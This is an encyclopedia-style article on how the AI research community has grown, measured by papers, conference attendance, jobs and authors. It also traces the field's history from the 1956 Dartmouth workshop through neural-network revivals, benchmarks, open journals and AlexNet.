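# The growth of the AI research community and its effects on research direction and norms

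## How many AI researchers there are, and what accounts for the growth

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the study of how to make computers do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. It is mostly a branch of computer science. Deep learning has dominated the field since about 2012. In this family of methods, a program made of many layers of simple connected units learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The number of people who publish AI papers has multiplied over the same period. Many of them come from other disciplines or from companies, and some have no institutional affiliation. Researchers disagree about how this growth has affected which topics they study, how they check results, how they release models and how much attention they give to safety.

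No one keeps a register of AI researchers, so every estimate of their number comes from counting something else, usually papers, conference registrations or jobs. These estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### What counts as AI research, and where it appears

*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) notes that bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has no agreed definition of AI, and that different search strategies return sets of papers that differ substantially in size and content.

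Some counts select AI papers by venue. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) counts 496,577 papers from 1990 to 2021, using 41 conferences, all but one from a list recommended by the China Computer Federation, and 146 journals that a standard citation index files under AI. Other counts select papers by content. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey, uses a program to identify AI papers from the titles and abstracts of English-language papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. It reports about 102,000 AI papers worldwide in 2013 and about 258,000 in 2024, when they made up 41% of computer science papers. Selecting by venue leaves out AI papers in medical journals, but a program that classifies by content may include papers that merely use AI terms.

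Careers in most sciences depend mainly on journal articles, but computing researchers publish primarily at rigorously peer-reviewed conferences, which often accept fewer than 20% of submissions. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), guidance for the Computing Research Association (CRA), describes these conferences as equal or preferred to journals. CRA had already addressed university committees used to journals in a 1999 memo, *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which objected to judging computer scientists by their journal articles alone. Some computer scientists still want the discipline to "grow up" and move to journals. *Computer Science Should Stay Young*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, defends conferences against this view.

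AI researchers value conference papers most, but journals publish about twice as many papers. Stanford HAI reports about 124,000 AI papers in journals and 62,000 in conferences for 2024. Counting only conference papers therefore omits about two-thirds of the combined total.

In peer review, other researchers, usually unpaid, read a submitted paper and advise whether to accept it. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI conference, takes anonymous submissions of up to nine pages. Several reviewers assess each paper, and an area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs their reviews. In its main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026) bars people from handling papers by anyone who has shared an employer or co-written an original research article with them in the last three years. In 2025 the conference accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions.

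Authors can share their work before that verdict. arXiv, a free server that the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded in 1991, lets researchers post preprints, which are papers made public before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that a submission is on topic and has scholarly value, but nobody referees it. NeurIPS allows authors to post preprints under their own names while the anonymous version is under review. The same work can thus exist as a preprint, a conference submission and a formal publication, and the counts at these stages may not rise and fall together.

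### Attendance and jobs

Conference attendance is the oldest and simplest measure. NeurIPS (2025) gives these figures in its fact sheet:

| Year | Attendance | Year | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 1,354 | 2018 | 8,648 |
| 2011 | 1,452 | 2019 | 13,000 |
| 2012 | 1,676 | 2020 (online) | 22,823 |
| 2013 | 1,994 | 2021 (online) | 17,091 |
| 2014 | 2,581 | 2022 | 15,390 |
| 2015 | 3,852 | 2023 | 16,382 |
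| 2016 | 5,231 | 2024 (hybrid) | 19,756 |
| 2017 | 8,008 | 2025 | about 26,382 |

Total attendance rose more than nineteenfold in fifteen years. The totals are approximate. The figures for 2025 (about 24,500 people in San Diego, 463 in Mexico City and 2,366 online) add up to about 27,300, slightly more than the stated total. The jump in 2020 and the fall after it reflect the pandemic more than the size of the field, since people could attend online without paying for a flight or hotel.

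Attendance grew by about 34% a year between 2012 and 2019, and by about 12% a year between 2019 and 2025. Growth in the research community may have slowed less than this, since venue size limits attendance. For its 2026 meeting in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris, NeurIPS (2026) guaranteed one place for each accepted paper in its core tracks, left most co-authors to register with the general public, and set up a waiting list for each city. Attendance also includes people who don't publish, such as visitors to the trade exhibition.

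Stanford HAI reports a total attendance of 101,120 in 2025 across the major AI conferences it follows, but someone who went to three of them is counted three times. Our World in Data, which republishes the series in *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2026), warns that the figures combine in-person and online attendance, which makes years hard to compare.

Counting jobs gives a much larger number. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States worked in AI development in March 2026, roughly 0.3% of all employed people. Rathinam and Kinoshita work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. Their definition covers jobs that require specialised knowledge, skills and abilities and that contribute directly to the technical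 development of AI systems: designing, training, adapting, scaling or deploying a model, or writing the software around it. It includes a project manager on such a team but not an analyst who uses AI tools to build dashboards.

To estimate how many people fit the definition, Rathinam and Kinoshita had experts label 1,023 job advertisements by hand. They used these and more than 60 automatic labelling rules to train a classifier, which they then ran on all US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of postings that were for AI development by the number of people employed in it. If half of the advertisements for data scientists are for AI development, the method counts half of all employed data scientists as AI developers. Nobody has tested that assumption directly for AI jobs, and it could fail where employers advertise new kinds of work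 that their existing staff do not do.

The definition of an AI worker affects the count far more than any error of this sort. Under CSET's earlier approach, which counted everyone in a broad set of occupations, the same data yield nearly 28 million AI workers, more than fifty times the narrower figure. The narrower figure is a better guide to who builds AI, but it is not a count of researchers. It includes data engineers who never write a paper, and it covers only the United States.

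Stanford HAI's survey includes a count of "authors and inventors", which is closer to a count of researchers. The company Zeki compiled it by identifying people from visible output such as papers, datasets and new models. For 2025, Zeki counted 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany, and about 523,000 across the 21 countries in the survey's chart. The chart excludes China, which publishes more AI papers than any other country.

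### Papers, authors and output per author

The number of publishing authors is the closest measure of what people mean by the size of a research community. Unlike attendance and job figures, it also lets researchers test whether the number of papers is rising because more people write them or because each person writes more. These two causes have different consequences for a field whose members review each other's papers.

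*Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the National University of Singapore, separates the two for computer science between 2010 and 2025. It uses three sources, one for each stage in a paper's life. The first is every preprint in at least one of arXiv's 40 computer science categories, counted once, in the year of its first version. The second is about 5.1 million journal articles and conference papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The third is the list of submissions, accepted or not, to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading deep-learning conference.

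Counting people in such records is harder than counting papers because names don't reliably identify people. Li and colleagues standardise accents, capitals and punctuation, and merge two spellings of a name only where at least two linked works point to the same profile. These steps lower the 2025 author count by only 1.4%. To learn what arXiv authors had published before they first appeared on arXiv, they match them to OpenAlex profiles using shared identifiers or a statistical comparison of publication histories. They find a profile for 98% of those who first appeared between 2010 and 2024. For ICLR, they have only names.

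Researchers who share a name are a harder problem, because they can be counted as one person. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London who has separately analysed arXiv authorship, points out that this happens more often in a larger sample. The error would make the growth in authors look smaller than it was.

The analysis rests on fractional counting, which divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. An author of a four-person paper receives a quarter of a paper. An active author is anyone with at least one paper in the source that year, and an author's fractional output is the sum of these shares. Because the shares in each paper add up to one, the shares of all authors add up to the number of papers, and it follows that

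papers = active authors × average fractional output.

This identity holds in every year. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log growth in papers between two years equals the log growth in authors plus the log growth in average output. Dividing each of these two terms by the log growth in papers gives the share of paper growth that each accounts for.

Dividing credit for each paper among its authors matters because teams have grown. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, find that the average computer science paper had 2.6 authors in 2000 and 4.6 in 2024. In the arXiv data of Li and colleagues, credit per author fell from 0.58 of a paper a year in 2010–2012 to 0.50 in 2023–2025, because the average team grew from 2.64 to 4.75 people. Without dividing the credit, productivity would appear to have risen sharply, from 1.54 papers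 per author a year to 2.36.

The years 2021 and 2025 show how the identity works. Li and colleagues sort the authors of arXiv computer science papers in those two years into four groups. Multiplying the size of each group by its average output gives the papers it accounts for:

| Group | 2021: authors × average = papers | 2025: authors × average = papers |
|---|---|---|
| Active in both years | 68,081 × 0.699 ≈ 47,600 | 68,081 × 0.988 ≈ 67,300 |
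| Active in 2021, not in 2025 | 87,539 × 0.342 ≈ 29,900 | – |
| First arXiv computer science paper after 2021 | – | 203,928 × 0.328 ≈ 66,900 |
| Earlier authors absent in 2021, back in 2025 | – | 36,574 × 0.493 ≈ 18,000 |
| **All active authors** | **155,620 × 0.498 ≈ 77,500** | **308,583 × 0.493 ≈ 152,200** |

The numbers of papers and authors both nearly doubled, while the average number of papers per author fell by 1%. On a logarithmic scale, the increase in authors accounts for about 101.5% of the increase in papers, and the fall in papers per author offsets the extra 1.5%.

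The 68,081 people who published in both 2021 and 2025 raised their own average by 41%, from 0.699 of a paper to 0.988. The overall average stayed flat because these continuing authors fell from 44% of active authors to 22%. By 2025, two-thirds of active authors had first appeared after 2021, and they averaged about a third as much as the continuing authors. Many individual researchers therefore publish a good deal more than they used to. Part of the rise, though, may come from following only people who stayed, since a doctoral student in 2021 could well be running a group by 2025.

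Output did not grow for all researchers. Li and colleagues rank authors by their publications in 2018–2020. Among the top 5% by first-author papers who published in both 2021 and 2025, the mean rose by about a third, while the median stayed at two papers a year. Under fractional counting, which divides credit for each paper among its authors, 56% of the corresponding top group increased their output and 43% reduced it. In 2025, 2,512 people had more than four papers' worth of credit. They made up 0.8% of active authors and accounted for 11% of the papers. Li and colleagues suggest that unequal access to advanced AI models and computing power, or unequal skill in using them, may explain the differences, but they do not test either explanation. They warn hiring and funding committees against treating the higher mean as a standard for everyone, since the typical author in the first-author group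 publishes as much as before.

### How far the result extends

The worked example covers all of computer science, including subjects such as databases and cryptography, but the result also holds for AI. Li and colleagues repeat the calculation for eight arXiv categories, including machine learning, computer vision, language and robotics, which together made up 70.5% of the growth in computer science preprints between 2010–2012 and 2023–2025. The increase in the number of authors accounts for 102.7% of the growth in these categories. At ICLR, the number of submissions grew 23.9-fold from 2017 to 2025, and the number of people submitting them grew 25.0-fold.

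Fractional counting could overstate how much of the growth comes from additional researchers. If laboratories began to list as authors the assistants they once thanked in a footnote, the number of authors would rise and credit per author would fall, even though the same people did the research. Li and colleagues also assign each paper to its first-named author alone, so that longer author lists make no difference. By this method, growth in the number of first authors still accounts for 97.4% of the growth in AI preprints. For computer science preprints between 2022 and 2025, after the release of ChatGPT, the figure is 91.1%, compared with 98.9% under fractional counting. This suggests that more papers per person began to matter a little in those years, but the increase in people still accounted for far more of the growth.

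The size of the growth is less certain. Between 2010 and 2023 the yearly number of computer science preprints on arXiv rose 12.3-fold, while the number of formal publications in DBLP only doubled. Some of the gap arose because more researchers began posting preprints. The share of DBLP's active authors with a preprint on arXiv rose by 25 percentage points. An established researcher who posts a first preprint raises arXiv's author count without enlarging the community. For DBLP, the identity implies about two and a half times as many active authors in 2023 as in 2010. The twentyfold increases at NeurIPS and ICLR were at the centre of deep learning, which drew people from the rest of computer science as well as from outside it.

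These data stop at the end of 2025. Contaldi counts arXiv submissions up to September 2026 and finds that the number of papers with a computer science label grew by 24% a year from January 2022 to November 2025. The number in the "artificial intelligence" category grew by 47% a year, and the number with no computer science label by 8%. In the first nine months of 2026, submissions in the artificial intelligence category were up another 43% on the year before, close to their earlier trend. Submissions accelerated suddenly in other fields in 2026, above all in mathematics, after the release of AI systems able to work for long periods unaided. Even in mathematics, additional authors accounted for 67% of the logarithmic growth in papers between September 2025 and September 2026, while higher output per author accounted for 18% and smaller teams for 15%.

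Li and colleagues conclude that when a literature grows because more people are writing papers, the number of potential reviewers grows too. This is relevant to the limits that conferences and arXiv placed on submissions in 2026, although whether the newcomers are ready to review depends on who they are.

### Who comes, and who stays

Turnover is high. Of the 155,620 people active in arXiv computer science in 2021, 56% posted nothing there in 2025. Newcomers and returning authors numbered 240,502, which is 57% more than the net increase in people, because some of them only replaced those who had dropped out. Their papers equaled 114% of the net gain in papers. However, absence in a single year is weak evidence that someone has left the field. Someone who does not publish every year, or who sends work straight to a journal, could count as inactive in 2025.

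Li and colleagues call an author an "entrant" in the year of their first computer science paper on arXiv. Most entrants from 2010 to 2024 were not new to research. About three-quarters had published before, most often in computer science. In a separate check against DBLP, 44% of the 2024 entrants who had no earlier arXiv paper of any kind, and whose records could be resolved, already had a formal computer science publication.

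Between 2010 and 2024, the yearly number of entrants with earlier computer science publications grew about sevenfold. The number who had published only in other disciplines grew twentyfold, and the number with no earlier publications grew slightly faster than that. In 2024, 26,104 entrants had published only in other disciplines, of whom 39.6% came from the life sciences and medicine, 35.3% from engineering, 8.3% from physics and astronomy, and 3.2% from mathematics. These figures cover computer science as a whole, since Li and colleagues do not report them for AI alone, and many of the biologists and engineers may have been applying computer science methods to problems of their own.

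Newcomers to computer science are more likely to keep publishing if their first paper has an established co-author. Li and colleagues tracked people for three years after their first recorded computer science publication, which fell between 2010 and 2022. Of those who had a co-author already published in the field, 70.7% published in it again within three years, compared with 51.5% of those on papers where everyone was new. In the third year itself, 41.4% of the first group published, compared with 27.7% of the second.

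An experienced co-author may well help a beginner keep publishing, by passing on skills, contacts and a sense of what reviewers want. But the comparison cannot establish this, because the two groups probably differed from the start. A doctoral student in a computer science laboratory has both an established co-author and a reason to keep publishing, while a team of hospital physicians may have wanted only one paper. Of the 174,201 people in the comparison, 91% entered the field on a paper with someone who was already in it.

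## A small field joined by outsiders, 1956 to 2011

Personal connections mattered a great deal in AI's first decades, when a few university groups received most of the US funding. In the 1980s thousands of physicists, engineers and others took up neural networks, and funders began to rank methods by a numerical score. These changes can be compared with the much larger growth after 2012.

### Dartmouth and the perceptron controversy

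Historians usually date the field of AI from a 1956 workshop, the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence. John McCarthy and his fellow organisers based it on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history that draws on 45 interviews and 90,000 papers, describe how the leading participants then took different approaches. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, wrote programs that imitated human problem-solving. McCarthy relied on formal logic, first at MIT and later at Stanford. Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many specialised modules. Historians call all three approaches symbolic AI because the programs manipulate symbols according to rules.

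Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, built networks of simplified neurons, which he called perceptrons. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and fires if the total reaches a threshold. Training changes the weights whenever the network gives a wrong answer.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights could not solve certain problems. The simplest is "exclusive or", in which a unit should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on. A unit with weights w₁ and w₂ fires when the weights of the inputs that are on add up to at least a threshold θ. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so θ must be greater than 0. It must fire for either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be at least θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is at least 2θ, which is more than θ, so the unit also fires when both inputs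 are on. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but researchers at the time had no good way to train networks with several layers.

A result about one-layer networks led most researchers to give up on neural networks altogether. Yet Minsky and Papert had only an "intuitive judgement" that more layers would not help, as Olazaran (1991) points out in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with people on both sides. David Block, a collaborator of Rosenblatt's, replied in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the one-layer machine typical, and that the potential of other machines was mostly unexplored.

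Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes the outcome largely to resources. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, at first called ARPA) had chosen symbolic AI before the book appeared, and the groups it funded had by far the best access to computers. Two other neural-network groups, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, had already moved on to other work. The Mansfield Amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget then required research to have direct military relevance, and a colleague recalled that Rosenblatt's grants "melted like summer snow". Olazaran concludes that the usual story, that the proofs showed neural networks were a dead end, was a result of symbolic AI's rise to authority.

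Rosenblatt's group could not train networks with several layers, and the field revived once others learned how. Olazaran's method goes too far here because it rules out technical superiority as an explanation for who wins a scientific dispute, on the grounds that the dispute itself decides which side counts as superior. The lack of money does help explain why so few people were left working on the problem.

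DARPA's choices mattered because the agency supplied about three-quarters of US funding for AI between 1964 and 1974, by one estimate that Olazaran cites. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed its early computing programmes, believed in funding "people, not projects". Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, recalled that outsiders saw an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of Newell, Simon or Minsky were in. He also remembered meetings where 20 or 30 grant holders helped the agency plan its next year or two of projects. According to Koch and Peterson, programme managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, so they watched how confidently a speaker presented it and how the other grant holders reacted.

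Cardon, Cointet and Mazières write in *Neurons spike back* (2018) that the symbolic movement long "mocked and ostracized" researchers who worked on neural networks. The idea of a machine that learns from examples was older than the Dartmouth workshop. Cardon and colleagues trace it to cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines, which flourished in the 1940s and 1950s. Some of the "outsiders" who joined AI in the 1980s were therefore reviving a tradition that the field had pushed aside.

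### The expert-systems boom

Before that revival, symbolic AI had its own commercial boom. Feigenbaum pioneered expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying if-then rules to facts supplied by human specialists. They worked well on narrow tasks, such as deciding which loans a bank customer qualified for, and companies invested heavily in them in the early 1980s. Buchanan (2005), in *Some Recollections about the Early Days of AAAI*, recalls that the boom raised attendance at the national conferences of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) for several years. The association earned substantial income from trade shows at the conferences and advertising in its magazine. Some of the extra visitors probably came for the trade shows rather than the research.

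People who had joined before the boom were uneasy about it. *A History of AI* quotes the opening of a 1984 conference session called "The Dark Ages of AI". The speaker described a fear among researchers with more than about four years in the field that inflated expectations would end in disaster. The same year, Minsky warned the public that expert systems were 15-year-old technology. Specialists had to encode every piece of knowledge by hand, and a gap could produce absurd results. One medical system diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the link between sex and such diseases.

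The warnings did not prevent the crash. In the late 1980s start-ups closed, grants and academic jobs became scarce, and many researchers left for industry. Koch and Peterson call this the second "AI winter", after one in the early 1970s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, disputes the first winter, arguing that AI faced prominent critics in the 1970s but its research community grew steadily. Both accounts agree that the field contracted in the late 1980s, although the number of people working on neural networks rose fast in the same years.

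### What physicists, psychologists and neuroscientists brought

John Hopfield, a theoretical physicist at Caltech, became interested in neural networks after attending neuroscience meetings at MIT, where he saw a "desperate need for theory". In 1982 he published a network that acts as a memory. Given a damaged version of a stored pattern, the network can restore the original.

Hopfield took the mathematics from the spin glass, a model of magnetic material in which each atom is a tiny magnet that tends to line up with the magnetic field around it. In his network, each unit i has an output oᵢ of 1 (on) or 0 (off). A weight wᵢⱼ connects each pair of units and has the same value in both directions. The units update one at a time, in random order. Unit i turns on if its total input, Σⱼ wᵢⱼoⱼ, is at least its threshold θᵢ, and otherwise it turns off. Hopfield then defined an energy for the network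 as a whole:

E = −½ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼoᵢoⱼ + Σᵢ θᵢoᵢ

When unit i changes its output by Δoᵢ, the energy changes by

ΔE = −Δoᵢ (Σⱼ wᵢⱼoⱼ − θᵢ)

If the unit turns on, Δoᵢ is +1 and the bracket is zero or positive. If it turns off, Δoᵢ is −1 and the bracket is negative. In either case, the energy cannot rise. Because the network has a finite number of states, it must eventually reach one that no update can change. To store a pattern, the user sets the weights so that the pattern is one of these stable states.

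In an example network of three units with thresholds of 0, the weight between units 1 and 2 is +1, and the weight between each of them and unit 3 is −1. The pattern (1, 1, 0) has an energy of −1 and is stable. If the network starts at (1, 0, 0), with an energy of 0, unit 2 receives an input of +1 and turns on, while unit 3 receives a negative input and stays off. If it starts at (1, 1, 1), with an energy of +1, unit 3 receives −2 and turns off. Both damaged versions return to (1, 1, 0). A network of N units can store about 0.15N patterns, although it does not always settle into the pattern nearest its starting point.

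The energy function let researchers prove how a network would behave, when before they had often had to rely on simulations. It also gave physicists a problem they already knew how to work on. Hopfield's standing helped too. Robert Hummel and Steven Zucker had circulated a report with a similar energy function in 1981, but it attracted much less notice. Hopfield told Olazaran that physicists would take a paper seriously from him that they might not have read from somebody else. One textbook author estimated that by early 1986 Hopfield and his first converts had brought in about a third of the people in neural computing.

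Psychologists, who wanted models of perception and memory, helped work out how to train networks with several layers, which Rosenblatt had been unable to do. In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues showed that back-propagation could train them. This method compares a network's output with the correct answer, then works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and how to adjust it. A year earlier, David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski had extended Hopfield's physics-based work into another training method, the Boltzmann machine.

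Wallich reported at the time, in *Two Societies Wage War Over Fertile Turf Of Hot, Young Field*, that engineers were using neuroscientists' findings about real nerve cells to improve the control of robot arms. *Contrasting Assessments of Interdisciplinarity in Emerging Specialties* (1994) found that papers on neural networks appeared mostly in physical science and engineering journals, while biology and psychology were more prominent among the works they cited. Biologists and psychologists may therefore have supplied more of the ideas than a count of papers would suggest, though disciplines also differ in size and in how they publish.

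### NIPS and the growth of the late 1980s

NeurIPS, known as NIPS in its early decades, grew out of this mixture. Fesenmaier, in *How Caltech Launched a Leading AI Conference*, traces it to a 75-person workshop on Hopfield's model that Yaser Abu-Mostafa organised at Caltech in 1982. A founder of a later neuroscience meeting, writing in The Transmitter, traces it instead to a series of gatherings at Snowbird in Utah. Abu-Mostafa and Ed Posner organised the first official conference in Denver in November 1987. Fesenmaier puts attendance at about 600, while a DARPA report puts it at about 750.

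The NIPS organisers recruited across disciplines. In Caltech's *The first NIPS (now NeurIPS)*, Abu-Mostafa recalls that one colleague acted as liaison to neurobiologists and another to physicists, and that the first two speakers covered the engineering and the biology of neural networks. Experimental neuroscientists often doubted the value of theory, and NIPS was one of the few meetings where their computational colleagues felt welcome. NIPS (2001) still described itself as an interdisciplinary conference for cognitive scientists, neuroscientists, physicists and statisticians as well as computer scientists.

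Growth this fast could leave a field's members knowing little about its past. Bernard Widrow, who had worked on neural networks in the early 1960s, went to the 1986 Snowbird meeting and found that nobody recognised him. When a speaker mentioned that Widrow had done something similar in 1963, Widrow raised his hand and introduced himself.

Michael Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, of MIT's Sloan School of Management, estimated from a database of abstracts that the neural-network community grew from 200 to 1,200 people between 1986 and 1988. Using more sources, they later found more than 3,000 people who had published on the subject in 1988 and 1989. They surveyed these researchers in 1990 and received 720 replies, a response rate of 38%. About 34% of respondents came from electrical engineering, 19% from physical science, 18% from computer science and 5% from psychology and cognitive science.

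Early and late arrivals in the survey also gave different reasons for joining. *The Role of Students in Pioneering New Fields of Science and Technology* (Rappa and Debackere, 1991) compared 95 academic "pioneers", who had entered before the field was respectable, with 282 academics who came later. Pioneers put more weight on intellectual interest, while later arrivals put more on funding, recognition, the opinions of leading researchers and how fast the field was growing. Nearly 70% of the pioneers had started as students, compared with about 54% of the others. The answers depend on memory and exclude pioneers who had given up, so the survey probably overstates how devoted the early entrants were as a group.

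Olazaran argues that the newcomers came to neural networks because others had already revived the field. The dates support this, since the main technical advances came between 1982 and 1986 and most people arrived afterwards. However, Hopfield and Rumelhart had come from other disciplines, so a few outsiders did change the field's ideas. The many who followed brought conferences, journals and funding. DARPA, which had long neglected neural networks, approved a 28-month programme worth $33 million.

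### A score in place of a reputation

Hopfield could draw on his reputation as a physicist. At about the same time, speech recognition researchers were developing benchmarks, which let people without a reputation win an argument. A benchmark is a shared dataset and scoring rule on which researchers compare methods. Koch and Peterson trace the modern use of benchmarks to DARPA, which wanted to return to speech recognition after years of disappointment. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings new to their systems, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. All teams would have to share their methods.

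Charles Wayne, another programme manager, organised the first contest in 1987. A team from Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings which words most probably produced a given series of sounds. John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's model, said that theory-minded linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and by a wide margin the next, when five more teams took part.

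Koch and Peterson contrast "organic" and "formal" evaluation of research. In organic evaluation, experts weigh several qualities, such as accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power, and agreement forms slowly through peer review, citation and use. In formal evaluation, a central body chooses one or a few measures in advance. Symbolic AI had neither a shared theory nor agreed tests, so its schools could argue indefinitely. Counting correct words settled at least one question, even though everyone knew that the count ignored meaning and treated trivial and important words alike.

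Koch and Peterson argue that clear scores also allowed the field to "rapidly integrate talent". A newcomer who has the data can see how well the best published method performs, learn how it works and try to beat it. A sceptic can check the result without knowing who the newcomer is or agreeing with them about how intelligence works. This lowers the barrier to entry, meaning the money, skill, equipment, credentials or contacts a person needs to do and publish research.

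DARPA's competitions did not remove the barrier to entry, because DARPA chose the problems and invited the teams, and competitors still needed data and computers. Public datasets made data easier to get. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, set up a repository at the University of California, Irvine, from which researchers could download datasets over the internet. Ranking methods by their performance on shared test data became routine in machine learning.

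Benchmarks may have been as much a result of the field's growth as a cause of it. In interviews for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers in language processing remembered a community where "everybody knew each other" and people judged a demonstration by whether any machine had done such a thing before. Benchmarks spread in that community in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as it expanded and statistical methods displaced hand-written rules. Some of those interviewed saw benchmarks as a way to keep track of progress once researchers could no longer do so through personal networks. DARPA did not invent the practice. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* dates the first benchmarks to the late 1950s, with a lapse in the 1970s and a revival in the late 1980s.

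Orr and Kang (2024) argue in *AI as a Sport* that researchers often make arbitrary choices when they build benchmark datasets, so the datasets miss much of the task they are supposed to measure. Koch and Peterson worry mainly that competition on a single measure eventually narrows the range of methods. That narrowing took a long time. Through the 1990s and 2000s, several families of methods performed about equally well, and each was popular for a time. Reviewers and theorists also cared about qualities other than benchmark scores. Many papers, for instance, included a "learning curve", which showed how many examples a method needed to reach a given accuracy.

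According to Koch and Peterson, this variety ended after 2012, when deep learning gained far more than its rivals from large datasets and graphics chips. If publication in a leading venue requires a record score, the safest plan is to make a small improvement to the current best method. Once bigger models reliably score higher, the companies with the most data and processing power have the advantage, and they have little reason to fund riskier alternatives. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a related preprint, adds that deep-learning models are so hard to interpret that experts struggle to judge them by anything except the score. Koch and Peterson call the result an "epistemic monoculture", a research community organised around one approach and one measure of success.

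The timing fits Koch and Peterson's account. In their sample of papers from 14 leading venues, publications on neural networks surge from 2013 while those on other methods stay level, so the other methods' share of the growing field falls. But benchmark contests had run for about 25 years without a monoculture, so scores alone cannot have produced it. Koch and Peterson also attribute much of it to cheap computing and corporate money. For newcomers, the important change is that winning might require more computing power than a university could afford, whereas in 1990 an unknown researcher could enter a contest with a clever method.

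### Free papers and shared software

An outsider competing on a benchmark also needs to be able to read about the leading methods and run them. In 2000 Leslie Pack Kaelbling of MIT founded the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which anyone could read online for free. The publisher Kluwer owned the field's leading journal at the time, *Machine Learning*, and charged universities and research centres $1,050 a year for it.

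On 8 October 2001, forty members of the *Machine Learning* editorial board resigned in an open letter, which Jordan (2001) circulated as *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*. According to the LISNews summary, *editorial board of the machine learning journal steps down*, the editors objected that restricted access limited contact between the existing community and a potentially much larger one, and that none of the revenue went to authors. They saw little reason to protect a publisher's income when researchers could distribute articles online themselves.

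Kluwer (2001) replied that its journal had unequalled prestige, rejected more than 55% of submissions and would continue. A new journal's main disadvantage was its lack of prestige, since authors need publications that employers respect. Forty established editors could give JMLR some of their own standing by moving together. Schölkopf (2021), one of JMLR's founding editors, confirms in his farewell note, *Message from outgoing co-EiC Bernhard Schölkopf*, that subscription fees and closed access caused the break.

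Sonnenburg, Braun and colleagues (2007) complained in *The Need for Open Source Software in Machine Learning* that researchers had developed powerful algorithms but did not openly share the code, so even a free article did not give readers a working program. The programs that did exist were hard to use and combine. Someone who wanted to build on a published method might have to rewrite the program from its description, which takes skill and time that a newcomer may not have. The group of sixteen, which included Yann LeCun, later a leading figure in deep learning, asked for stronger incentives to release code under open-source licences, which let anyone use and modify it.

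Their remedy was to give software the same standing as a paper. Programmers would submit their code for peer review along with a short article that others could cite. One researcher who helped plan the scheme argued in a blog post, *Open Source ML Software Track in JMLR* (2007), that money follows academic recognition and citation, so software needs both to attract support. JMLR opened a section for such articles that year.

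## How software, courses and preprints made entry cheaper, 2012 to 2022

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the main contest in image recognition by a wide margin. Its makers had written much of their own software, which took rare skill. By 2018 a student could download equivalent software, data and even trained networks for free. Entry into AI research had become much easier, but companies had also begun to compete for AI researchers, and that demand may explain some of the field's growth.

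### AlexNet and the move to deep learning

The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, and her students gathered the photographs from the internet and paid online workers to label them (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, Computer History Museum). From 2010, competing teams trained programs each year on the same 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested the programs on new photographs. Because a photograph may contain several objects, a program could name five categories per photograph. The "top-5 error" is the share of test photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

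Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet, a convolutional network, with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across a whole image, so it can detect a shape wherever it appears. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reported a top-5 error of 15.3% in the ImageNet contest, against 26.2% for the second-best team. A version trained only on the contest's images had an error of 16.4%.

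The network had 60 million adjustable weights and took five to six days to train on two graphics processing units (GPUs), in a computer in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. The three researchers expected better results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Other groups therefore had a winning method and a plausible way to improve it, and could try without a corporate laboratory.

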